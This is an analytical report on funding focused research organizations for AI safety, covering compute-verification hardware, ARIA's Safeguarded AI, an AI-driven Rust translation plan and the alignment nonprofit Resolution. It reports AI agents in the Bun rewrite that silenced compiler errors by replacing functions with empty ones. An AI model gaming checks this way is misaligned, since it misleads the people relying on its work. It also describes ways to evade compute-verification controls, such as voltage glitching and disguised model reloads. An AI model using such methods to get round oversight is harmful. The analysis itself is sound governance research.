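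Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to B and C. B performs 1,000 more, C performs 500 more, and both send their results back to A. A's log lists 2,000 for A, 1,000 for B and 500 for C, for a correct total of 3,500. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and C would report 2,500. A would add these to its own 2,000 and get 7,500, because its 2,000 would be counted three times.

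If A then performs another 400 FLOPs, its own entry rises to 2,400. B's log still correctly shows 2,000 for A, because none of B's data depends on A's latest work. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips with their counts at zero, and loading the model as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock records a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of everything that enters. An auditor could certify that the data with a given fingerprint is, say, human-written text. Or the system could refuse any large file until its fingerprint was several months old.

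With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs would need ten runs with nine waits between them, a total of 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and get 30 months.) The delay would make cheating very slow, but it would also inconvenience honest developers who wanted to train on recent data that no auditor had seen.

The method can undercount computation, as its designers acknowledge. If 1,000 chips each try to solve a problem and only one succeeds and sends its answer, the log omits the work of the other 999. Developers who train models on machine-written solutions may discard many failed attempts, so the official count could be well below the computation they used.

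### Could a determined government break it?

A state could probably tamper with the hardware if it didn't mind being caught. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can likely defeat the best enclosures that exist today. One cheaper attack is to disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that it accepts software it should reject.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* borrows a three-way division of the actors that hardware might need to check. Ordinary companies aren't looking for ways to break the rules, and Longview thinks other methods can check them. Hardware probably can't stop a hostile state that breaks the rules openly. That leaves covert cheaters, who will break an agreement only if they expect to get away with it.

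Inspections work well against covert cheating because AI training needs so many chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips under an agreement and secretly tampers with 1,000 of them. If inspectors examine 500 at random and always recognize tampering, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is more than 99 percent. If they recognize tampering only half the time, the chance is still about 92 percent.

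This calculation applies to attacks that leave a mark on each chip. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software could let an owner compromise every chip at once without opening any of them, and inspectors would find nothing. David Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher who helped write the overview, argues that engineers can remove such flaws by proving the software correct. He is less certain about physical attacks, as he explains in his talk *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025). But even proven software could be flawed if its specification leaves something out, and a design that governments rely on will attract very capable attackers.

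### Surveillance and control

A company might reasonably object to a device that monitors everything its chips do and is under someone else's control. Dalrymple's requirements address this objection. The owner must be able to trust that no future update will let an authority read its data or interfere with its computations. The hardware must work when data can flow in but not out, which rules out secret reports to a government. The hardware may block a computation only under a policy that the authorities have disclosed.

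A system that met these requirements would be less intrusive than an inspector with access to the code. It would still give the authorities a lot of power, because the requirements protect the owner's secrets but deliberately not its freedom to run what it likes. Dalrymple gives the example of a worldwide limit of 50,000 tradable permits for running advanced AI agents. A country that had accepted the chips to count FLOPs might not want to accept such a limit.

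The voting rule therefore matters as much as the electronics. If three of five countries can change the rules, any three can impose a restriction on the other two. Requiring four makes this harder but lets any two block an urgent repair. The parties could also build in guarantees that no update can remove, such as a minimum level of performance. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in that permanent part without the users' cooperation.

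Changing rules quickly creates a similar tension. Dalrymple wants rules that can change about every ten minutes so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. If chips also needed a new license that often, a technical failure at the issuer could stop a large share of the world's AI systems.

### What it would take to build

Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into four projects and estimate the labor for each. The table adds a cost for each project, calculated at $350,000 per person-year, the rate for a mid-range FRO.

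| Project | Main deliverable | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | A tested tamper-evident design for existing data centers | 2–10 | $0.7–3.5 million |
| Guarantee processor | A review of existing network cards and an open processor design | 12–44 | $4.2–15.4 million |
| Record of computation | A language for describing what chips do, with tools to check it | About 24 | $8.4 million |
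| Automated checks | Programs that decide whether the record meets a rule | 14 or more | $4.9 million or more |
| Total | | 52–92 or more | $18.2–32.2 million or more |

Together, the four parts would take 17 to 31 people three years, which is almost exactly the size of an FRO. That total excludes the work of combining the parts and the fees for manufacturing test chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole effort would cost $10 million to $100 million.

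Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the overview, made a similar estimate in their proposal for IFP. They call for a three-year program with a budget of about $30 million, run either as an FRO or like a DARPA program. At the rate above, that would pay for 29 people. The program would end with a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and industry would then turn the open specifications into products.

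In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne cited only one flexHEG prototype, which takes detailed measurements of a chip's power consumption. These measurements are useful because they are hard to fake, but the prototype does much less than the interlock described above. Longview mentioned an early version of a narrower tool, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip answers messages from servers in known places. Longview wanted the tool to be more accurate, and wanted tests of whether a chip's owner could make it report a false location.

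### The funders and the residency team

Longview, which advises donors, invited proposals for verification hardware until June 2025 and expected to give $2 million to $10 million in all. It said it might provide a seed grant, also of $2 million to $10 million, for a flexHEG FRO that would aim to produce working devices in two to three years. Even $10 million would have paid for only 29 person-years, between a third and a little over half of what the four projects need. A grant that size would also have used up the whole program, so an FRO would have needed other donors almost immediately.

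ARIA has supported the idea by commissioning the flexHEG report and paying for the residency. ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*, a newsletter from autumn 2025, describes the residency team as building "verifiable hardware-enabled government systems to ensure AI safety", where "government" is presumably a slip for "governance". Neither the newsletter nor Convergent Research's invitation to the December pitches names the team's members or describes what they would deliver.

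It is just as unclear what the team did later. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) names Meridial and Echo Labs as Convergent's first British FROs, so the hardware team hadn't launched as an FRO by the end of April 2026. Its members may have started a company, joined another project or given up. ARIA knew the subject well when it made its choice, and one of its program directors, Nora Ammann, is still working on it. *Nora Ammann (ARIA)*, a profile for a research fellowship, lists "secure silicon" among the foundations she wants to build for checking claims about AI systems.

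If the team let Convergent or ARIA publish its plan, a future founder could learn which parts the team thought it could finish, which chipmakers it had spoken to, and what the reviewers doubted.

### One team or several?

A verification hardware project has a product that a founder can name and a reviewer can test. The case for a single engineering team is also good, though weaker than it first appears. Longview wants everyone on one team because the hardware, firmware and security problems depend on one another. For instance, if the enclosure surrounds only the chip, all data leaving the chip must be encrypted, which changes what the processor must do.

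Petrie and Aarne describe their four projects as mostly independent, and they deliberately keep the processor separate from the enclosure, noting that different parties may need to make them. A Chinese government might not trust an enclosure and a processor that both came from one American nonprofit, however openly it worked. A single team could still build the first complete version and publish how the parts connect, so that others could make their own. People from outside the team should be the ones who try to break it.

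Such a team could plausibly build a prototype in three years. The least certain part is the record of computation, which Petrie and Aarne say needs significant research before anyone can deploy it. They suggest finding out early how often technicians have to repair AI chips and exactly when instructions change a chip's memory. Both questions would make good preliminary projects of the kind Gamick recommends, because a bad answer to either could rule out the preferred design before donors spend $30 million. The team could then switch to simpler checks.

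### Companies already sell part of it

Ammann and Dalrymple argue that the market won't build this hardware in time, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. They also describe strong commercial demand from developers who want to prove that their models passed safety tests without handing the models over, and from customers who want to know which model they are paying for. They compare the technology to the odometer, which made used cars easier to sell by showing how far they had traveled. But carmakers supply odometers as a standard part without a nonprofit's help, so the comparison partly undermines their case.

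Companies have started developing ways to check how AI chips are used. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab use security features in existing processors to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. Nvidia sells chips with some of these features. MATS's *Lucid Computing* describes another company that develops secure, verifiable AI infrastructure. Petrie and Aarne give tamper-resistant enclosures lower priority because they expect companies to develop these to protect their models from theft.

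These products may be good enough for a regulator checking companies in its own country, where a large secret effort to defeat them would be hard to hide. They offer less protection against an owner who can take the hardware apart in private, and they can't stop an owner from running different software that keeps no record. A government also has little reason to trust a closed product from a company in a rival country. Investors are therefore least likely to fund an open design that hostile governments can each inspect. An FRO should concentrate on that and buy or copy the rest.

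### Getting it into data centers

Adoption is the hardest part of the plan. An FRO could finish a good prototype on time and still have no users. A neuroscientist can try E11's method by ordering the genes, but nobody can install an interlock in a working data center without the operator's permission. Changes to the chip's design or firmware also need the cooperation of the chipmaker, which owns the design and holds the firmware signing keys.

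The schedule depends on the same companies. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI work. If work had started in April 2025, it would reach that point between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies are building so many data centers this decade. Adding parts to existing machines would be quicker, perhaps two to four years if the parts fit easily, but would give less protection.

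Operators will also care about cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 1 to 2 percent increase would be acceptable in normal circumstances, 5 percent if regulations demanded it, and 20 percent with strong political support. By their rough calculation, encrypting everything an Nvidia H100 chip sends over its fastest links would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. Dedicated circuits might reduce this, but the estimate suggests that few operators would install the full system voluntarily.

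Governments could require this kind of hardware but are unlikely to do so before it exists, and chipmakers have little reason to build it before governments ask. A public prototype could help by showing officials that the rule they want is feasible. Longview accepts such a prototype as a route to impact, alongside selling a finished mechanism to chipmakers.

Export controls may give chipmakers a better commercial reason to develop verification. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that governments could allow sales to more countries if chips could prove where they were and how their owners were using them. A chipmaker with no interest in arms control might still pay for verification if it opened a market. Location is much easier to check than the contents of a training run, so location verification would make a sensible first product.

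Before committing $30 million, donors could test demand by asking the founders to find one data center operator willing to run the prototype on a few racks and one chipmaker willing to assign an engineer to it. Either would be better evidence of future use than a letter of support from a government that hasn't yet agreed to any limits.

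## Proof-checked software: Safeguarded AI and the Great Refactor

Dalrymple would address software flaws in verification hardware by proving the software correct. He was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA program that aims to extend such proofs to many more kinds of system. In 2025 ARIA offered £18 million of this to a new nonprofit that would have resembled an FRO, then withdrew the offer because commercial AI was improving so quickly. The Great Refactor, an IFP proposal for an FRO that would use AI to rewrite old software in a safer language, has a similar problem. In May 2026 one engineer using many AI agents did about a year's worth of such rewriting in 11 days.

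### A model, a specification and a proof

Under the original plan for Safeguarded AI, people would write a mathematical model of something an AI system might control, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then design a controller and supply a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. ARIA called the AI system responsible for reducing risk a "gatekeeper", and wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The most capable AI would stay in a secure facility, and only the narrower, checked product would leave.

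A water tank is a simple example. In the model, a controller adjusts the water once a minute and halves its distance from the target level, after which unpredictable demand moves the level by up to 10 centimeters. The specification requires the water to stay within 50 centimeters of the target. As evidence, the AI system offers a tighter bound of 20 centimeters. If the water starts within 20 centimeters of the target, the adjustment brings it within 10, and demand adds at most 10, so it is still within 20. The same reasoning applies every minute, so the water never gets near the 50-centimeter limit.

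A checker has to confirm only that one step, however long the AI system spent searching for the controller and the number. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan Ammann published in May 2026 after taking over as director, calls such evidence a certificate. She expects that people often couldn't write the certificate for a complicated system by hand but could train a neural network to serve as one.

The proof applies only to the model, however. If a burst pipe changed the water level by 45 centimeters in one minute, it could end up 55 centimeters from the target. The certificate would still be mathematically valid, but the tank might overflow.

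### The organization ARIA decided not to create

ARIA divided the original program into tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications, and wanted a single organization to do all the machine-learning research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June call for proposals, specified a British nonprofit with funding from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. A company or university could set up a separate nonprofit but couldn't run the research itself. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere, which would have brought the budget to £21.6 million, or about $29 million. That is a normal budget for an FRO, although FROs usually spend it over a longer period.

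ARIA was unusually concerned with who would control the results. It required a board whose only mission was to ensure that the organization developed and released its AI for the benefit of humanity, and security strong enough to protect the models from theft. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on their technical plans and up to 40 on matters such as governance, security and future income. ARIA expected the organization to outlast the program and planned for it to take over maintenance of the other teams' code in August or September 2027.

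ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but it never chose a winner. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple says that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before applications closed, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody, because AI companies seemed likely to develop many of the abilities he wanted without ARIA's help. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

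So ARIA canceled the organization and kept the program. Ammann writes that the £18 million has gone to the tools instead. She also changed direction because the original plan depended on countries agreeing that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, and she now thinks they are less likely to agree in time. Vilkinsons (2026), who runs HASH, a company working on the program, similarly says in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million was for fine-tuning leading models to make them better suited to verification, and that this no longer seems necessary.

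Dalrymple's technical judgment looks sound so far. Within six months, Anthropic's Claude models had found serious flaws in the Firefox browser and rewritten a large program in another language. Neither job required a formal proof, so these results support his judgment only indirectly. Still, a new nonprofit might well have spent much of 2026 hiring people to develop abilities that it could soon have paid an AI company to use. The decision also cost little by the standards of research funding, since ARIA had paid only for proposals.

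But AI companies replaced only the research. They didn't supply a board with no commercial interest and the power to block a dangerous release. The revised program funds research on how to govern verification technology, which is useful but doesn't give anyone that power. The tools also lost their planned maintainer. One open question Ammann lists is who will maintain the code, write the documentation and set standards after 2027. A small organization could take on that job, and it would have a much clearer product than the one ARIA canceled.

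### What the program pays for now

Safeguarded AI now aims to let large numbers of AI agents build and check mathematical models together. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 groups working on the theory, most of them at universities. ARIA asked them to produce one shared, dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems will use to write models, specifications and certificates. Other teams are building the software. One idea is a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that thousands of agents can safely build on one another's work. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which SQL databases are built.

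The program's first large application is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a May call for proposals, offers £20 million for software components with proofs of their most important security properties. ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams" of two to four people each, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, to build the components. A separate "red team" will get £2 million to £3 million to attack them. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

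One suggested target is the part of a private network that decides which devices may connect to which others. The specification would require that only authorized devices can find and reach a given machine, even when an administrator adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. Another is SSH, the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely. ARIA also invites teams to verify proof checkers themselves, which is sensible given the flaw researchers found in Lean's kernel that July.

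Such components have taken a lot of labor to verify. According to ARIA, seL4, the secure core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a blue team of three working for 15 months would verify about 1,300 lines. AI therefore has to make the work many times faster for the program to produce much that people can use. ARIA allows up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, and spending the full amount over seven cycles would use about half of a £3 million award.

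Some evidence suggests that this can work. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models tried to write programs with proofs for 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a version of Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. An earlier DARPA program showed that verified software could withstand determined attackers, in a test that included a helicopter built to carry a crew. But a complete system is harder to verify than a collection of separate tasks.

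The red team is valuable because it can find attacks that the specification left out. It will have only a week per cycle to attack up to five systems, although it can watch the blue teams work beforehand. A week without a successful attack is therefore encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the systems are secure. Proofs of this kind also don't cover phishing, badly configured systems or tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on tricking people or compromising suppliers account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cybercrime.

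ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs but lets them keep ownership of the software. If a team takes no steps toward using or selling it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can make the team release it openly or give the commercial rights to someone else. Convergent could copy this rule for tools that FROs develop. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, but as of mid-November ARIA still said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would announce the teams later.

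### A plan to rewrite 100 million lines

A cheaper way to make software safer is to rewrite it in a language that prevents certain mistakes automatically. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, proposes an FRO that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030.

Much of this code is in C and C++, which let a program read or write parts of its memory that it shouldn't. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was a mistake of this kind in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. An attacker could send a server a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and ask for them all back. The server would return the few characters and whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that memory errors cause about 70 percent of security vulnerabilities in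 C and C++ code.

Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that might use a piece of memory after releasing it or release it twice. A Rust program also stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. A server written in Rust with the same mistake would probably have dropped the connection or crashed instead of leaking its keys.

Rust doesn't prevent a programmer from giving the wrong person access to a file, and an attacker who can make a program stop may still be able to take a service offline. Programmers can also mark sections of code as "unsafe" to get around some of the compiler's rules, often to use an older C library. Bradley and Sastry mention the damaging 2021 Log4j vulnerability as an example of how few people maintain important software. Log4j is written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors, so translating it into Rust wouldn't have fixed that flaw.

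The FRO would first look for libraries that many programs depend on and few people maintain. AI systems would translate each one and improve its structure. Automated tests would then compare the old and new versions, and specialists would review the result. Finally, staff would help maintainers and Linux distributors switch. Bradley and Sastry give a five-year budget:

| Item | Cost over five years |
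|---|---|
| 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check translations | $69.9 million |
| Grants to the maintainers of open-source projects | $10 million |
| Rent, insurance and other overheads | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |
| Total | $98.15 million |

That is about twice the top of the usual range for an FRO, but only about $1 for each line of code. The 15 Rust engineers would provide 75 person-years, so each would have to check about 5,800 lines every working day. Nobody can review code properly at that speed, so automated tests would have to catch nearly all the mistakes.

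IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that criminals exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, at a cost of $4.8 million each, that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, and that 70 percent involve memory. On those figures, translation saves about $18,900 per vulnerability, so the code would need to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or one per thousand lines, to save $2 billion. At one per ten thousand lines, the savings would fall to $200 million. That would still be twice the project's cost, but only if people installed the new versions.

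The government would pay $50 million to $75 million and technology companies much of the rest. DARPA already funds research on the translation itself through its *TRACTOR* program, which aims to automate the conversion of C into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. One of the program's teams is building formal models of both languages so that software can certify a translation as correct, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). Bradley and Sastry want the FRO to use the best available methods and spend little on inventing new ones. They chose an FRO over another DARPA project or a government team because it could hire more freely, take private money and change direction as AI improved. In June 2026 IFP was still inviting people to build it.

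### Half a million lines in 11 days

By then an engineer had tried something similar. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer, and Sumner was tired of fixing the resulting crashes one by one. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to rewrite it, during which they couldn't have fixed or improved anything else.

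Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Anthropic's model Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, then had Claude write up the results as a guide. He tested the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one AI agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the code but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

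The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents overwrote one another's work, and some got rid of errors by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner mostly fixed such problems by changing the agents' instructions. On the eleventh day, Bun passed its whole test suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

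The AI services would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Three engineers at $350,000 per person-year would have cost about $1 million, so the time saved was much more impressive than the money saved.

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in making Anthropic's model look good. But some of his claims are easy to check. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed in July that Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, was running on the Rust version. Bun's developers had then released that version to other users only as a preview.

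Sumner also reports 19 known cases in which the rewrite broke something that used to work, all since fixed. In one, a check contained a step the program needed. The Zig version ran that step every time, but the Rust version skipped it in the finished program, so a feature for reloading web pages worked for developers testing Bun but failed for some of its users. Rust's compiler did not flag the mistake because the code used memory safely.

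About 4 percent of the new code is in sections marked unsafe, mostly because Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. The rewrite therefore considerably reduced the risk of memory errors but didn't eliminate it.

### What this leaves for the Great Refactor

Translating 100 million lines would take about 187 projects the size of Bun. If each project took 11 days, ten teams working in parallel could finish in about seven months. The AI services would cost about $31 million at the price Sumner gives, six times what Bradley and Sastry budgeted. Prices may fall, and C libraries may be easier or harder to translate than Bun. Still, AI has made it look possible to finish the translation itself by the original deadline, even for an organization that starts in 2027.

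Testing is more likely to delay the project. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks, and its tests are in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner had also written the original program and could decide himself when to accept the new one. The Great Refactor would look for libraries with good tests and few maintainers, but libraries that volunteers neglect are likely to have poor tests too. The FRO might have to write most of the tests itself, and would need to learn which odd behaviors other programs rely on.

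Maintainers would also have to want the Rust versions. Suppose the 100 million lines came from 1,000 libraries. Over five years, the five staff assigned to adoption could together spend about six working days on each library, and the grants would come to $10,000 per library. A volunteer who has looked after a C library for 20 years may not know Rust, and may not want to take responsibility for 100,000 lines that an AI system wrote. If that person keeps developing the C version, somebody else must repeat every change in the Rust version, or the two will diverge.

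For many libraries, it may be better to have AI find and fix bugs in the existing code than to translate it. ARIA cites one Claude model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and another that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A maintainer can accept a ten-line repair much more easily than a new program. Translation makes more sense for code that handles untrusted data and has recurring memory errors, such as software that reads images or network messages.

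An FRO should therefore drop the target of 100 million lines, because it rewards the team for translating whatever code is easiest. A better target would be for major Linux distributions to adopt Rust versions of 100 libraries, each with a named maintainer and two years of funding. The team would need fewer engineers to supervise translation and more people to write tests and work with maintainers. At half the original budget, the team could spend about $490,000 per library.

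### How well each project fits

| Question | ARIA's planned organization | The Great Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a named product? | Only loosely: AI abilities that would support other teams' proofs | Yes: Rust versions of particular libraries |
| Does it need one engineering team? | Yes, mainly for security | For the shared tests and tools; separate teams could translate the libraries |
| Would investors and universities leave it undone? | No, as ARIA came to believe | Not the translation methods; probably the testing, adoption and upkeep |
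| Can the team finish in three to seven years? | It had two years of money and no clear end | Yes, with a limited list of libraries |
| Will someone use it and keep it afterwards? | Other ARIA teams would have used it | Only where maintainers agree |

The most useful lesson from ARIA's canceled organization is that any FRO whose main product is an AI ability risks being overtaken by other developers. When ARIA designed the program, it was reasonable to think that nobody else would train AI to do this work, but that had changed by the time ARIA was ready to choose a team. Funders of such an FRO should check before each large payment whether a commercial model can already do the job. Tests, specifications and agreements with maintainers should keep their value for longer, since better AI makes them more useful.

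### Behavior that nobody can specify yet

The Great Refactor is unusually easy to specify, because the new program should do what the old one did, without the memory errors. For SSH, published standards describe most of what the software should do. A water tank or power grid needs a model as well, but engineers can measure whether the water level or the voltage stays within its limits.

A specification for a general AI assistant is much harder to write. For example, a formal version of the rule that it must never mislead a user would have to define what the user believes before and after reading an answer, which of those beliefs are false, and which omissions matter. An answer can leave a false impression even if every sentence in it is true. Nobody has a mathematical model of human beliefs that is good enough for this, so a proof assistant would have no formal statement to check.

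People may disagree about the rule even when they can measure the outcome. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Suppose an AI system recommends an operation that carries a 2 percent risk of death to a patient who has a 30 percent risk of dying without it. A rule that capped the risk at 1 percent would forbid the operation, while a rule that compared it with doing nothing would allow it. Neither rule accounts for pain, cost or whether the patient wants the operation. Ammann leaves such choices to the people they affect, and the program funds research on how to collect and combine their preferences.

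AI systems can help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases that a draft rule handles badly. They can also make the problem worse by producing rules faster than anyone can read them. If the same system writes both the specification and the program, one misunderstanding could affect both, and the proof would still succeed. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to put most of their effort into checking specifications and assumptions.

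The original plan for Safeguarded AI avoided some of this difficulty by checking a narrow product rather than the goals of the AI that designed it. That works for a grid controller but not for an assistant that millions of people consult about anything they like, because there is no narrow product to check. Verified software could still limit the damage the assistant could do, for example by preventing it from reaching other computers. That would protect people from some failures of alignment, but the assistant might still have the wrong goals.

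An FRO could build and maintain tools for testing specifications, and could probably finish a good version in five years. It couldn't promise a formal definition of good behavior in that time, because researchers don't yet agree on what the definition should contain or whether one is possible.

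## Resolution: an alignment nonprofit built for open-ended research

Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues founded Resolution in 2026 to work on alignment questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. Like an FRO, it is a nonprofit with donors and a full-time staff, but it has several times the money of a typical FRO, is pursuing many lines of research at once, and hasn't published an end date.

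Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. His co-founders came from AISI's alignment team, which ran a £30 million program called the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. They launched the nonprofit in June as Sequent but changed the name about two weeks later because a friend's formal verification startup was already using it, as Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

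### Aiming for higher confidence

AI developers mostly test a model, find bad behavior and train it away. Resolution calls this approach reactive, because it can work well while giving anyone little idea of when it will fail. A model that behaves well in a ten-minute test might behave differently when it runs a company's computers for a month. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants to find reasons to expect good behavior in tests to continue in real use.

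One approach is to understand learning better. If researchers knew when during training a model learns to flatter, developers could intervene at that point. Another approach is to prove an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Irving has worked on the theory of a training method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. A theorem might show that honest arguments win when both systems argue as well as possible. But training might never produce systems that argue that well, and Resolution hopes learning theory can fill this gap.

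"Large enough" could also mean a very large number. Suppose a theorem limited the chance of unsafe behavior to 1,000 divided by the square root of the number of training examples. A developer would need ten billion examples to bring the limit down to 1 percent. Resolution also plans to prove its guarantees under simplifying assumptions, since it doesn't expect to prove them for real neural networks. It would then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can, but a developer would still have to judge how much the remaining differences matter.

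Resolution admits that it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own. If it pursued five independent approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41 percent. That chance would be lower if all five depended on the same mistaken assumption.

### Why the founders wanted one large organization

Several small nonprofits already study alignment theory. Resolution says none has yet changed how companies train their largest models, and gives several reasons why a bigger organization might do better. Researchers with different specialties would talk every day. If separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months, they would do so six times in three years, which may be all the time there is. A large organization can also spread the cost of security over many projects, and AI companies may refuse to share their newest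 models with anyone whose security is weak.

The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have solved the problem of access. They stayed independent partly because they think safety research at these companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They also expect that some of their results may be evidence that alignment is very hard, which is easier to say loudly from outside a company.

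The parts of E11 Bio's imaging system all have to work together, but Resolution's theorists could work separately and still produce something useful. Resolution is structured accordingly, with a handful of research directors who will choose their own topics and staff and report to Irving. Convergent says a building full of excellent researchers is not an FRO, and Resolution is fairly close to that, although its researchers share a general aim.

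Resolution also plans to automate as much of the research as possible. AI agents can already run experiments and prove difficult theorems, but they are worse at deciding which theorems are worth proving. Resolution hopes to filter the agents' ideas using both theory and experiments. Suppose agents produce 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and each filter passes 90 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones. After one filter, a third of the remaining ideas would be good, and after two independent filters, about 70 percent would be. The improvement would be smaller if both filters missed the same mistakes. Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

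### Money, staff and term

Coefficient Giving, which also supports Convergent, gave Resolution $160 million after a six-week process. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The full grant is almost five times the cost of Convergent's average FRO. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and Resolution hopes to raise much more from others if its early work succeeds.

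Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A September job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000, far more than most nonprofits pay. If 60 people earned an average of $400,000, salaries would come to $24 million a year. The base grant would cover those salaries for four and a half years, with nothing left for computing, offices or benefits. Neither the launch post nor the grant announcement gives a fixed term.

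| Feature | Typical FRO | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | One named tool, dataset or method | Theorems, experiments, training methods, or evidence that alignment is hard |
| Team | One engineering team | Several research divisions with their own directors |
| Date to stop | Three to seven years after the start | None published |
| Defined user | Researchers who need the tool | AI developers, who would have to change how they train models |
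| Neglected by investors and universities | Yes, in principle | Largely, at this scale and speed |
| Budget | $20 million to $50 million | $160 million, about a third of it conditional |

Resolution therefore fits the argument about neglected work fairly well, but not the rest of the FRO model. Among Watney's proposed X-Labs awards, it would belong with the X01 institutes for basic science. Resolution doesn't call itself an FRO, so this isn't a criticism.

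### Why an open question resists milestones

When E11 promises a barcode with 30 bits, the goal is clear, and the team can report its progress as 18 bits out of 30. A team asking whether debate can keep a superintelligent system honest can't measure its progress this way, because the answer might be yes or no, or the team might discover that it had asked the wrong question.

A team with a 15 percent chance each year of finding the crucial idea has a 56 percent chance of finding it within five years. If four years pass without success, the chance for the fifth year is still 15 percent at best, and the donor can't tell whether the team is unlucky or hopeless. An engineering team that has built four of five parts by then has given its donor much better evidence of whether it will succeed.

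A numerical target can also make the research worse. If a donor paid for a proof, due by month 18, that debate is safe, the team could assume that the judge never makes mistakes. The theorem would be true and meet the target, but developers would learn little about real judges. This may be why the conditions on Coefficient Giving's extra $52 million concern staff and computing rather than discoveries. Those conditions are easy to check, but they measure the research's inputs, so the donor still needs experts to judge the results.

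Resolution's newest teams are even further from a fixed plan. The philosophy team's agenda is still "under development", and it wants people who can find important questions where the criteria for success remain unclear. Another team studies agent foundations, the basic theory of how minds form concepts, make decisions and deal with other agents. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he wants curiosity to motivate the team's research, because without it people tend to drift away from the confusions they need to resolve. This approach suits basic research but would be a poor fit for an FRO.

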